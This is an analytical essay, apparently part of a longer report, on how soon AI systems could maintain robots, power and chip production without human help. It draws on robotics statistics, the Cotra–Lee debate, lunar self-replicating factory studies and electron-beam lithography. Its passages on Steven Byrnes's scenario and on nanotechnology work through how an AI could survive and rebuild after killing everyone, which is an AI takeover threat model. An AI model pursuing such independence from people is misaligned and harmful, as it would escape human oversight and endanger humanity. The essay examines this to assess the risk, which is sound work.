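Factories were using about 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. In a later release, the federation (2026) puts the world average at 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. South Korea has the highest ratio, at 1,066, but even there manufacturing employees outnumber robots by about nine to one. Companies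 also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for moving goods.

Many industrial robots make electronics. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026) reports that China's electrical and electronics industry installed 96,400 in 2025, more than its carmakers did. But a typical industrial robot stays in one place and repeats programmed movements, so few of the 5 million could go to a broken pump and repair it.

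Humanoid robots matter here despite their small numbers because they could in principle use the doors, stairs and tools that people use. The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) reports the International Federation of Robotics' first count, which found that about 7,000 were sold in 2025 for industrial and professional service use. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) puts production that year at more than 20,000. Some of the gap exists because the federation leaves out consumer and military robots.

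Interact Analysis, a market research firm, estimates that customers put only about 10% of the humanoid robots made in 2025 (roughly 2,000) to real-world use, mostly in small trials. The rest went to research, data collection and entertainment. Susanne Bieller, secretary general of the International Federation of Robotics, told Reuters that many buyers were research institutions or companies using the robots to generate training data. Carmakers, among the keenest early customers, were testing single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers per plant.

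The humanoid robot industry is new. Unitree, a leading Chinese manufacturer, sold 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025 and shipped more than 5,500 in 2025 alone, according to its prospectus, as reported in Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Unitree also warns in the prospectus that large-scale commercial adoption remains uncertain, according to The Standard's *What is Unitree and why are China's humanoid robot makers racing* (2026).

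Counts of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 worldwide, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026). Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). A Chinese industry report gave more than 40,000 for China alone.

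According to *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026), the Chinese report also claimed that the industry had moved on to routine deployment at scale. But *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) describes robots working on trial factory lines. Smart Analytics Global found that more than 70% of shipments went to industry and commerce, compared with about 50% a year earlier, but that relatively few robots were doing economically productive work. If the share in real use is still about 10%, the first half of the year added between 1,900 and 4,000 working humanoids.

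Manufacturers' targets are a poor guide to how many robots they will make. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reported that Tesla planned to make 5,000 of its Optimus robots in 2025. Interact Analysis found that Chinese companies made over 90% of that year's humanoids, which leaves only about 2,000 for all other companies, including Tesla. American AI companies may find it harder to get the Chinese machines, since the United States banned imports of some of them in July 2026 on security grounds.

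### Repetitive assembly

Robots do best when the same parts arrive in the same place every time. In November 2025, the American company Figure reported on an 11-month trial of its humanoid robots at a BMW factory in South Carolina. The robots lifted sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them in a welding fixture. Figure said they ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 parts, about one every 50 seconds. Its targets were an 84-second cycle, more than 99% of parts placed correctly, and no human intervention during a shift.

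This is a real job at close to factory speed, though the figures come from the manufacturer and the robots only loaded parts. A success rate of 99% is also less impressive than it sounds. A robot on an 84-second cycle attempts its task about 430 times in a ten-hour shift, so it would fail four times a shift. The table assumes that a person needs two minutes to put each failure right, and shows how many people a million such robots would need:

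| Share of attempts that fail | Failures per robot in a ten-hour shift | People on duty for a million robots |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43 | 143,000 |
| 1% | 4.3 | 14,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.43 | 1,430 |
| 0.01% | 0.04 | 143 |

Cotra asks whether an AI population would need a million people or a thousand, and the answer depends largely on those last fractions of a per cent. Going from 99% to 99.99% would do more to make people unnecessary than going from 90% to 99%, but it would be much harder to see in a demonstration.

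### Fine handling

Some of the best evidence on server assembly comes from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Jianlan Luo and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a robot arm to push a memory module into its slot on a computer motherboard. The arm practised on real hardware, and a person took over the controls whenever it went wrong. The system learned from both the corrections and its own attempts.

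After an hour and a half of this training, the arm succeeded without help in all 100 test attempts, taking an average of 4.8 seconds. An arm that had only imitated human demonstrations succeeded 29% of the time and took longer. The researchers got similar results for fitting a solid-state drive.

The arm learned each skill separately, on one set of parts and in one fixed workspace, so a different motherboard would probably require more training. This would matter less to an AI than to a company with a single robot, because once one arm has learned to fit a part, every identical arm can run the same software, whereas each new human technician has to learn the job.

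Other robots handle a much wider range of objects. Amazon's engineers reported in 2025 that a robot with force sensors had put away more than 500,000 items on crowded fabric shelves in a warehouse, about as fast as a person would. In November 2025 the American start-up Physical Intelligence reported that a robot had made espresso drinks for 13 hours. The model controlling it had been trained partly on its own mistakes and on human corrections.

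In data centres and fabs, robots have mostly taken over selected steps of a job. Microsoft researchers in 2024 described prototypes that handle the plug-in optical parts of network cables and clean the ends of the fibres. Lam Research, which makes equipment for fabs, introduced a mobile arm called Dextro the same year. A technician brings it to a machine and guides it while it tightens bolts or fits replaceable parts. Lam says it fits them more than twice as accurately as people do by hand. That accuracy could improve a fab's output a good deal, but the robot still needs a technician.

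### Unfamiliar faults

Repair is harder than assembly because somebody first has to find out what is wrong. Current AI models can help with diagnosis, but a robot then has to carry out a sequence of steps that it may never have practised. Even a robot that completes each step 99% of the time would finish a 50-step repair without an error only 61% of the time. At 95% per step, it would do so 8% of the time. It could do better if it noticed its mistakes and recovered from them, as people do.

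The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a robotics contest, gives some idea of how well robots handle long tasks. Entrants controlled a simulated robot through 50 household jobs that combined moving around with two-handed work. The winning system scored 26%, with partial credit for unfinished jobs, even though the organisers had supplied 200 human demonstrations of each job. Housework is different from server repair, and newer systems may well score higher. But the jobs were familiar, and the simulation left out the wear and breakage of real hardware.

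### Scattered outdoor sites

Robots that work on power lines, pipelines and mines would also have to travel and cope with weather and rough ground. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid robot called Tien Kung 3.0 demonstrated how to inspect a power facility. Inspection only requires looking, so it doesn't show that a robot can do the digging, climbing and lifting that repairs require.

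The 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge final tested something closer to repair work. Robots had an hour to drive a vehicle, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall and do four other tasks on a mock disaster site. People steered them over a deliberately unreliable connection. Only 3 of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks, the fastest in just under 45 minutes, and many robots fell over. Robots walk far better now, so the falls are weak evidence about their balance today. But the results show how much trouble a human operator could have when the robot's body and the connection were poor.

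In his debate with Cotra, Lee gave the example of Starship's sidewalk robots, which already worked when he visited the company six years earlier. The robots are boxes on wheels that deliver lunch at four miles an hour. They seemed useful and didn't seem to need a major breakthrough, and Lee wrote that they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profits slowed their spread.

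### Is the problem the software or the body?

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that hardware does not hold robots back. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could neither see nor think. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have also used them to build structures under water and perform surgery. Binder expects that an AI able to do every remote job could operate such machines too, since some of those jobs require spatial reasoning and real-time control.

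He adds that robots do not need excellent hands. Amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers operated by a cable. Once machines do the work, engineers can also redesign it for machines, for instance by mounting a tool directly on a robot's arm.

Remote operation is a good way to test whether a robot's body is adequate for a job. If a skilled person can do the job through the robot's cameras and motors, only the software is missing. Between 2009 and 2011, operators at the JET fusion experiment in England used remotely controlled arms to replace thousands of wall tiles inside the reactor, which shows that robot arms can do skilled maintenance.

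But the operators at JET had a site and tools prepared for remote work. At the Fukushima nuclear plant, where the damage was unplanned, workers did not retrieve a first sample of melted fuel until November 2024, more than 13 years after the accident. The sample weighed less than a gram, and the reactors hold an estimated 880 tonnes. Before that, workers had assembled the retrieval device's pipes in the wrong order and its cameras had failed. High radiation makes Fukushima an extreme case, but plenty of human intelligence still could not quickly make up for the limits of the machines there.

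The split hook is weaker evidence than it looks, because its user usually has another working hand and can feel some of the grip through the tension in the cable. Binder also concedes that remote control was worth the trouble only where a person could not be present. Remote control shows that machines can do a job, but not how fast or cheaply they can do it.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, argued in a 2025 essay, "Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity", that humanoid robots lack the touch data they need to become dexterous. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, but many robotics companies train their humanoids on videos of people working, which don't record what the hands felt. Clara Collier, summarising the argument in the debate between Cotra and Lee, said robots may also lack the sensors needed to produce the right training data. She also gave the usual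 reply that self-driving cars make up for cameras inferior to the human eye by adding lidar and radar, and a robot hand could likewise add other sensors.

Brooks describes an experiment in which a person picks up a match and lights it in about seven seconds. With anaesthetised fingertips, the person takes about four times as long but still lights it. This shows how much people rely on touch. However, an AI with enough time and robots might accept work that slow, even though an employer would not.

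Durability is a harder problem. Lee contrasts a human body, which can work for decades in all sorts of conditions, with a prototype that runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days. Figure reported that the forearm was the part that failed most in its BMW trial, which partly supports him. Interact Analysis lists immature AI, a severe shortage of physical data and inadequate hardware endurance as obstacles, which suggests that neither side of this dispute has the whole explanation.

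Whether robots are durable enough to maintain themselves depends partly on how much of their working time goes into repairs. If a robot works for *u* hours between breakdowns and each repair takes *w* hours of robot labour, repairs take up a fraction *w*/*u* of the fleet's working time. For robots that broke down after a week of continuous work (168 hours) and took eight hours to mend, that would be about 5%. The fleet could easily spare that much labour, as long as robots could do the repairs and factories kept supplying the parts. But if 1% of the weekly repairs in a fleet of a million each needed a person for eight hours, they would require 2,000 full-time workers.

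Robots that break every week would be a bad purchase for a company that could hire people. So durability may matter most before an AI is on its own, because companies will not build millions of robots that lose them money. Better software could also reduce breakdowns. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* describes AI that predicts failures, which would let owners replace a worn motor on schedule.

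### A forecast by language models

Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, tried to estimate how far off self-maintaining AI is by asking language models. His 2024 preprint on the Japanese server Jxiv, *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, lists 21 technologies that AI systems would need to survive physically without people, including self-repair, the supply of spare parts, energy, sensing, learning and self-replication. He drew up the list with the help of ChatGPT.

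He then had versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini rate the difficulty of each technology from 1 (solvable within a few years) to 5 (might take more than a century). The models rated each one under four conditions: with people helping on site, with people helping remotely, without people on Earth, and without people in space.

Four of the five runs produced broadly similar answers, with difficulty rising as human help decreased. For AI systems alone on Earth, two of those four runs produced estimates of a century or more for many of the technologies. The other two produced estimates of several decades to a century for everything except self-replication and ethical abilities. Yamakawa concludes that full independence would probably take more than 100 years at the current level of technology, but that human help could shorten this considerably.

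The fifth run, the second with Gemini, reversed the order and rated working alone in space as the easiest condition. Most technologies got a rating of 2.5 there, which implies a few decades. Yamakawa treats this as a possible insight and suggests reasons such as plentiful sunlight and a stable environment. More likely, the model misread the scale or the columns. If the same model can give opposite answers to the same question, both answers are weak evidence.

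The ratings have other problems. A language model asked for its common sense will largely repeat what people wrote before its training ended. Yamakawa notes that the first run drew on text from before September 2021. Several of the 21 items concern ethics, including the ability to follow human norms, which an AI would not need to keep its chips running. The paper also dates all its runs to July 2023, before Google released Gemini. Yamakawa warns readers not to trust the predictions too much.

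His more useful point is that faster computers can speed up research on learning and adaptation, which doesn't have to wait for physical processes, but can't speed up experiments with hardware. If he's right, the software part of the robot problem could shrink quickly, while the hardware part would shrink more slowly.

### Ten years or fifty

In 2026, Cotra thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within 10 years. Lee, that same year, put the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

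Cotra and Lee differ in large part because they disagree about whether the build-up of robots has begun. Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed that robot bodies matched human ones and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth is very predictable once it starts. But he does not think today's humanoids count as the start of that growth, because they are clumsy, wear out quickly and cost too much to repair. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

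Those 10 to 20 years are not a pessimistic estimate. Counterpoint Research expects manufacturers to ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If production started at 50,000 a year and doubled annually, and no robots wore out, the total would pass 50 million after 10 years, 100 million after 11 and a billion after 15. Cotra's forecast is therefore at least arithmetically possible if the 10 to 20 years start with the robots of 2026. If they start only once a human-equivalent prototype exists, Lee's median of 50 years implies that he expects to wait roughly 30 to 40 years for one.

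The forecasts therefore depend heavily on whether software or bodies are holding robots back. Cotra leans towards the view that humanoids are not yet useful mainly because their software is bad, which she thinks was also the main problem with self-driving cars. If so, better software could make tens of thousands of existing robots useful almost at once. She expects large gains in general intelligence, and expects companies to automate physical work in parallel with software. Lee answers that the software in self-driving cars was also slow to improve. Ten years ago Waymo's cars handled 99% of cases correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

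Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many bodies an AI population would need, and where. Cotra imagines millions of bodies, of which perhaps only thousands would have to be human. Lee thinks thousands would be far too few, because the remaining 1% of the work is spread over the whole world. If a mine in Chile supplies something the AI needs, somebody has to be at that mine. He concedes that if a thousand bodies were enough, an AI could use humanoids that broke down every week, because it could constantly repair or replace them.

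Cotra's forecast also includes a route without humanoids, in which superintelligent systems might direct people and robots in laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves. She finds it hard to put a very low probability on this. Lee agrees that enough smart AIs would probably find a way, but thinks it might take a different kind of technology and decades of work. He points out that aeroplanes outperform birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. Human hands, which heal after a cut, may be similarly hard to match with steel and plastic.

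For the next two or three years, Cotra and Lee would both watch how many humanoids companies make and how capable they are. Cotra would also track progress in robotic hands, and would like to know whether anyone could build an excellent one for $100 million. If general-purpose robot software stagnated, she would expect the humanoid route to take longer. Lee would look especially at cost and ease of repair. He says large numbers of cheap, reliable humanoids would show he was wrong even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs.

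Cotra and Lee would interpret the spread of specialised robots differently. Cotra would count any automation of the AI production stack as progress, whether by humanoids or by fixed robot arms. Lee expects fixed arms and self-driving vehicles to take over 95 to 99% of the work in many jobs, with employers hiring people for the rest. If robotics advanced quickly but few humanoids appeared, he would take that as a sign that people were still essential.

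The figures for 2025 and 2026 support Cotra on production and Lee on usefulness. Counterpoint estimates that humanoid shipments nearly quadrupled in a year, faster than the doubling in Cotra's question. But Interact Analysis expects no large-scale commercial breakthrough until after 2032, and most buyers so far want humanoids to study, to collect training data or to display. That demand could run out well short of a million robots unless the robots start doing enough useful work to justify their cost.

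## Could an AI manage with a much simpler supply chain?

Most robot parts come from the same kind of worldwide supply chain as chips. Reproducing that whole chain would be an enormous job for an AI. But companies built it to make things cheaply for billions of customers, and an AI that only had to keep itself going might need a much simpler one. Engineers have studied for decades how simple a supply chain could be, mostly for use on the Moon.

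### Closure

In 1980, NASA gathered engineers and scientists to plan the use of automation in space. Their report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), proposed a lunar factory that would build copies of itself from local soil, starting with 100 tons of machinery from Earth.

The group built on an idea of the mathematician John von Neumann, who had imagined a machine floating in a "sea" of spare parts. The machine picks up a part, checks it against a list of instructions, and either attaches it or throws it back. Once it has assembled a duplicate, it copies its instructions into the duplicate and switches it on. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that von Neumann's machine finds its parts ready-made, while a lunar factory would have to make them.

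A self-reproducing industrial system's closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that it can make for itself. The study's engineering chapter, *Feasibility*, also counts control, since a factory that needs instructions from Earth is incomplete too. A factory with full closure can make enough of every kind of part it contains, and make them fast enough.

Engineers would reach closure by filling gaps. If the factory cannot make a certain bearing, they add a machine that can, but that machine has parts of its own, which may require further machines. The process ends only if each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part. If a design starts with *N* kinds of part and each requires *r* new ones, the final number is

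*N* / (1 − *r*)

A design with 1,000 kinds of part would grow to 2,000 if *r* were 0.5, to 10,000 if it were 0.9, and to 100,000 if it were 0.99. Nobody knows the value of *r* for a real factory, and *Feasibility* says the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy is unknown.

The last few per cent of closure are the most expensive. For each chemical element, the study calculated how much lunar soil the factory would have to process per kilogram of new machinery:

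*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*)

Here *O* is the element's share of the machinery, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the fraction that the factory manages to extract, which the study set at 93%. Copper makes up about 14 parts per million of the soil, so machinery that was 1% copper would need about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram. The scarcest element, relative to need, sets the total:

| Mix of materials | Elements | Soil per kilogram of machinery, for full closure |
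|---|---|---|
| Everything US industry consumed | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| A shorter list of what people use, without fuels | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The study's own factory design | 18 | 45 kg |

All three mixes passed 90% closure with only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil. An AI on Earth would have an easier time, because ores and scrapyards contain most metals in far higher concentrations than lunar soil. The drop from 2,984 to 45 supports the idea that a system designed for simplicity can be much easier to supply.

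The study suggested settling for 90 to 95% closure and importing the rest, which engineers call vitamin parts. This would work well for a space agency, which at 96% closure would have to launch only a twenty-fifth of the mass. But an AI that had killed everyone would have nobody to import from, so even a system with 96% closure would last only until its stock of the other 4% ran out.

### Why chips are the hardest part to make

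Engineers most often planned to import chips. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote the systems engineer George Friedman's observation that it takes many tons of equipment to make a few ounces of microchips. They estimate that a chip-making machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as a chip. At one chip a minute, it would take 24 days to make its own weight in chips, and it still would not have made another machine.

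Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada, reached a similar conclusion in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016). He counted around 30 physical and chemical processes in a chip factory, many of which need large stocks of chemicals, and called such a factory "totally infeasible" as part of a self-replicating system. He therefore turned to simpler electronics such as vacuum tubes, which might control a lunar digger but would be no use to an AI. The ENIAC computer of 1945 had about 18,000 tubes, whereas an H100 chip has 80 billion transistors.

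A lunar factory needs only a few light chips to control its machines, so it can easily import them. But an AI runs on chips, so a factory that makes 96% of its own parts by weight could still lack nearly everything the AI needs to run.

Nobody has built the lunar factory. The NASA team proposed starting with a robot that could assemble a copy of itself from ready-made modules, then moving on to smaller parts, including finished chips, and only later to the machines that make parts. According to Freitas and Merkle, NASA never funded the work.

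Friedman's best evidence that full closure is possible was the American economy, whose factories collectively make more factories. People run those factories, though, and automating even one can be hard. The LessWrong post *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* proposes a machine shop that could copy itself. A commenter replied that a former employer had spent more than a decade trying to fully automate its production, with robotic cells that cut, cleaned and measured parts. The commenter said machining still needs people to change worn cutting tools and pull out tangles of metal shavings, and blamed the lack of an AI that could control a robot arm well enough, which is the obstacle most likely to shrink.

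### One AI, a solar panel and two robots

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that a system that couldn't make all its own parts could still last a long time if it inherited enough of them. He made the argument in a discussion under his essay "Foom and Doom 1", where a critic had written that most stories of AI takeover treat logistics as trivial. In the critic's view, an AI's robots and solar cells would stop working within weeks or months of modern industry's collapse, and an AI that had not automated the economy first might need at least 300 to 3,000 years to recover.

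Byrnes asked the critic to imagine that everyone suddenly dies, leaving one AI as capable as von Neumann running on one chip, with a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. The robots can build more robots from salvaged parts, and whenever they find another chip and solar panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. He thought the AI would take a long time to make new chips, but that it would have as long as it needed.

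The critic answered that power stations would fail within weeks. Byrnes pointed out that he had included the solar panel for this reason. The critic then conceded that an AI independent of the grid could rebuild supply chains, although painfully and slowly, but still maintained that the delay matters. If an AI needs years of real-world work before it can do without people, people have more time to catch it.

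The concession was generous, since Byrnes's scenario has several premises that he did not establish in the thread.

The answer depends partly on how much hardware one AI would need. Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives a 75% chance that a gaming PC with one Nvidia RTX 4090 would be enough for an AI of von Neumann's ability to think at human speed. He reasoned from the brain, which has about 10^14 synapses, each passing on 0.1 to 1 signals a second. At one operation per signal, that is at most 10^14 operations a second, and the RTX 4090 can perform about 8 × 10^13. He thinks good software would need far fewer operations, because it wouldn't have to imitate neurons in detail.

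This forecast is about a kind of algorithm that nobody has found yet, and it assumes that researchers have already spent about three years making it efficient. Byrnes first estimated that the brain's stored knowledge takes up 10 gigabytes or less, then raised the limit to 100 after a reader reminded him of people who had memorised thousands of books. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, which is below the new limit, but he kept his headline guess.

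The table compares his guess with larger ones. It assumes that a gaming PC draws 600 watts and that a 400-watt solar panel averages 70 watts over the year, allowing for nights and clouds.

| Hardware for one AI | Power | Solar panels |
|---|---|---|
| One gaming PC (Byrnes's guess) | 0.6 kW | 9 |
| 16 H100s, enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters | 20 kW | 290 |
| 3,600 gaming PCs (median forecast on the website Metaculus in early 2023) | 2.2 MW | 31,000 |
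| 10,000 gaming PCs | 6 MW | 86,000 |

Byrnes admits that his story fails if every robot needs 10,000 high-end GPUs to control it. The second row of the table is probably the closest match for today's models. Two robots could not install 290 solar panels before the grid failed, but an AI that had taken over a building next to a solar farm would not need them to. The H100s could also run many copies at once, so each copy would need less power than the figure in the table.

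Solar power has practical problems too. Most home systems shut down when the grid does, as Byrnes notes, so a robot would have to rewire them. Panels can last 30 years, but the electronics that convert their output often fail sooner, and car batteries wear out within several years. An AI that was in no hurry could do without most of the batteries by switching itself off at night.

Spare chips look like less of a problem, because a small population of AIs could run on salvaged ones for a long time. Byrnes expects an AI to find GPUs in houses all over the world and many more in data centres. If it stored a million chips and ran 10,000 at a time, losing 9% of the running ones each year, it would use up 900 a year, and the stock would last more than a thousand years if the stored chips didn't deteriorate. In practice the stock would run out much sooner, because damp and corrosion would ruin hardware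 stored under leaking roofs.

The weakest premise concerns the robots. Byrnes cites robots costing about $20,000 that students built and that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal. People operated them, and people mended them when they broke. Suppose that each robot works for a week on average before a random failure, and that another robot can always repair it in eight hours. The average time before every robot is broken at once, so that none can mend the others, depends heavily on how many there are:

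| Robots | Average time until all are broken |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12 weeks |
| 4 | 19 years |
| 6 | 1,800 years |

So the two robots in the thought experiment would probably be too few, but a handful more would remove that danger, and Byrnes says an AI would realistically have many. Faults that robots can't fix are a more serious problem. If 1% of failures were beyond repair, each robot would last about two years, and the group would have to build a replacement for each one at least that often. Nobody has shown that robots can build a working robot from old cars and appliances, at any speed.

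Byrnes's scenario seems possible, but it needs an efficient AI, a prepared site and robots much better at repair than today's. The critic's estimate of 300 to 3,000 years assumes that the AI has little compute and that the best ores are gone. The assumption about compute is fair for a single chip, but less so if the AI can collect thousands. The assumption about ores leaves out the metal that people have already refined, which would still be there in cars and buildings.

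### Electron beams instead of ultraviolet light

Such an AI would eventually have to make new chips. Byrnes argued that it could do so with a much simpler industry than today's, using electron-beam lithography as an example. He said these machines are far easier to build than extreme ultraviolet ones and have better resolution. They are slow, so he imagined warehouses a kilometre across holding millions of them, which no company would pay for.

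An EUV machine fires a laser at droplets of tin, turning them into a hot plasma that gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. A mirror collects the light (ASML slides, 2023), and more mirrors carry it to a mask that holds the pattern for one layer of the chip. The machine then shrinks the reflected pattern onto a wafer coated with resist, a material that changes where the light hits it. The process is fast because the light prints a large area at once. One current model, with an upgrade, can print up to 220 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML delivers 3rd generation EUV chipmaking tool for 2nm and beyond*. ASML's newer "high-NA" machine prints finer details at 175 wafers an hour, according to van Gerven's *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner* (2025).

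An electron-beam machine draws the pattern directly on the resist with a focused beam, without a mask. LaPedus, in *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool*, reports that one such machine can draw features smaller than 5 nanometres, compared with 13 for standard EUV machines and 8 for high-NA ones. So Byrnes is right about resolution. de Boer (2023), in *Multi e-beam direct write*, writes that engineers have used electron beams for lithography since the 1970s and that the only real limitation was speed.

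The time to write one layer on a wafer is roughly

*t* = *D* × *A* × *c* / *I*

where *D* is the electric charge the resist needs per square centimetre, *A* is the wafer's area, *c* is the fraction of it that the beam has to expose, and *I* is the beam's current. A standard wafer has an area of 707 square centimetres. With a fairly sensitive resist (100 microcoulombs per square centimetre), a quarter of the area exposed and a fine beam of one nanoampere, one layer takes about 4,900 hours, or 205 days. A stronger beam would be quicker, but electrons repel one another, so it would also be blurrier.

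Engineers can speed this up by using many beams. LaPedus reports that the Californian company Multibeam puts about 18 small electron columns in one machine and claims ten times the productivity of a single-beam tool, though it doesn't intend the machine for the most advanced chips. The machines that write masks for EUV have hundreds of thousands of beams and take about ten hours to cover 130 square centimetres. PatSnap's *EUV Lithography vs Multi-Electron Beam*, a page from a software vendor, gives a goal of 10 to 20 wafers an hour for future multi-beam machines.

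| Type of electron-beam machine | Time per wafer layer | Machines to match one EUV machine at 220 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One fine beam | 205 days | about 1.1 million |
| Ten times as fast | 20 days | about 110,000 |
| Mask writer, used on wafers | 54 hours | about 12,000 |
| Multi-beam goal | 3 to 6 minutes | 11 to 22 |

These figures are rough. The mask writers draw features about four times larger than those on the chip, so they would probably be slower on wafers, and no company has demonstrated the rate in the last row in production. Still, going by the first row, Byrnes's "millions" is a reasonable number for simple machines. Nobody has built his warehouse because it would need so many of them. LaPedus gives the price of a standard EUV machine as $180 million, so a million simple machines could compete only if each cost less than $200.

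An AI trying to survive would not need to match an EUV machine's output, so it could use far fewer than a million single-beam machines. If its chips had 14 layers that required the finest patterns, and each wafer held 60 chips the size of an H100, a thousand machines could write those layers on about 130 wafers a year. That would yield 7,700 chips if none were defective, enough to replace yearly failures among about 85,000 chips at a 9% failure rate. Real output would be lower because many chips would have defects and the AI would also need memory chips.

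An AI might be able to use older optical lithography machines instead of electron beams. These machines use light at 193 nanometres and can make chips down to what the industry calls the 7-nanometre generation if they print each layer in several passes. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of 2020, belongs to that generation and has about a third of the H100's speed. An AI that outlived people would inherit many more of the older machines than EUV ones, and it might keep some running by stripping others for parts.

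### What the fab would still need

Replacing EUV would eliminate the laser, the tin plasma, the masks and the mirrors that only Zeiss makes. It would leave most of the rest of the fab in place:

- silicon wafers, and so pure quartz, polysilicon and furnaces to grow the crystals
- resist, solvents, and dozens of other chemicals and gases at very high purity
- machines to deposit thin films, etch them, implant atoms, polish the surface and clean it between steps
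- ultrapure water, filtered air and a steady power supply
- instruments to find defects and to line up each layer with the one below
- high-bandwidth memory, packaging and testing

The electron-beam machines also require specialized equipment. Multibeam's *Our Products* describes a chamber with ultra-high vacuum and isolation from vibration and electrical interference. Mask writers with many beams also use a microchip to switch the beams on and off, so the simpler fab would need chips before it could make any. It could use salvaged chips at first.

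Byrnes's argument about cost applies to some of these items too. A fab could use cruder machines if slow production and many faulty chips were acceptable. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, then a student, made 100-transistor chips in his family's garage, mostly with second-hand equipment. He bought the silicon and the chemicals, and his transistors were about a thousand times wider than those in modern chips. His project shows that one skilled person can perform the basic steps, but it is little guide to how far anyone could simplify a process that has to produce billions of working transistors on every chip.

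### Biological and molecular manufacturing

Living things already reproduce without factories. A bacterium in a suitable broth can copy itself, including all its molecular machinery, in about 20 minutes. If an AI could build its hardware in a similar way, it might need no mines, chip factories or long supply chains.

The engineer Eric Drexler set out the most ambitious version in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and *Nanosystems* (1992). He proposed machines that would build products, mostly of stiff, diamond-like materials, by placing reactive molecules exactly where they were needed. Freitas and Merkle describe his design for a manipulator arm of about 4 million atoms. Placing a million atoms a second, it would handle its own mass in 4 seconds, compared with 24 days for their chip-making machine. Nobody has built the arm, so that speed is only a design target.

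Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligent AI could develop such machines quickly, starting from proteins and with very little experimentation. This would weaken the argument from dependence, because the AI could replace human industry before people knew it was happening.

Living cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves from common materials at room temperature and can grow a powerful computer, the human brain, that runs on about 20 watts. Byrnes has suggested that an AI unable to make chips might grow brain-like tissue in vats instead. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell objected that such brains would take too long to train. Byrnes answered that this would hardly matter to an AI willing to spend decades rebuilding.

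Cells and brains don't show that Drexler's stiff machines would work. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that a manipulator's "fingers" would be too fat to fit around a reaction and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Drexler replied that his machines would not have fingers and would bring molecules together much as enzymes do. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and that biology cannot make a crystal of silicon, or most of the other materials modern technology depends on. If he was right, biological machinery would not be an easy way to make today's kind of chip.

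The physicist Richard Jones raised a different problem in *Soft Machines* (2004). Molecules at this scale constantly jostle one another and stick together. Cells use this, because their parts are flexible and find their places by random motion, but the same jostling and sticking would disrupt rigid gears and arms.

Accuracy is another obstacle. An arm of 4 million atoms would come out perfect only 2% of the time if one placement in a million went wrong, and 67% of the time if one in 10 million did. Cells make mistakes far more often when they build proteins, but they tolerate many of the errors and destroy or replace many of the faulty molecules. A molecular factory would need to be much more accurate than cells or have a comparable way to cope with errors.

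In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell doubts that designed machines could do much better than life, arguing that cells are already close to the best possible nanomachines in their use of energy. That is a good objection to the idea of machines that outcompete all life, but an AI seeking independence from people would not need to beat cells if it could make them build what it needed.

It remains unclear how much experimentation this would take. In 2006 a review by the US National Research Council found that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency that Drexler's systems might reach, and called for laboratory demonstrations. A more concrete warning comes from the J. Craig Venter Institute, where researchers tried to design a bacterium with the smallest possible set of genes. Their first design, based on what biologists then knew, did not produce a living cell. They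 succeeded in 2016 after further rounds of testing, but still did not know what 149 of the bacterium's 473 genes did.

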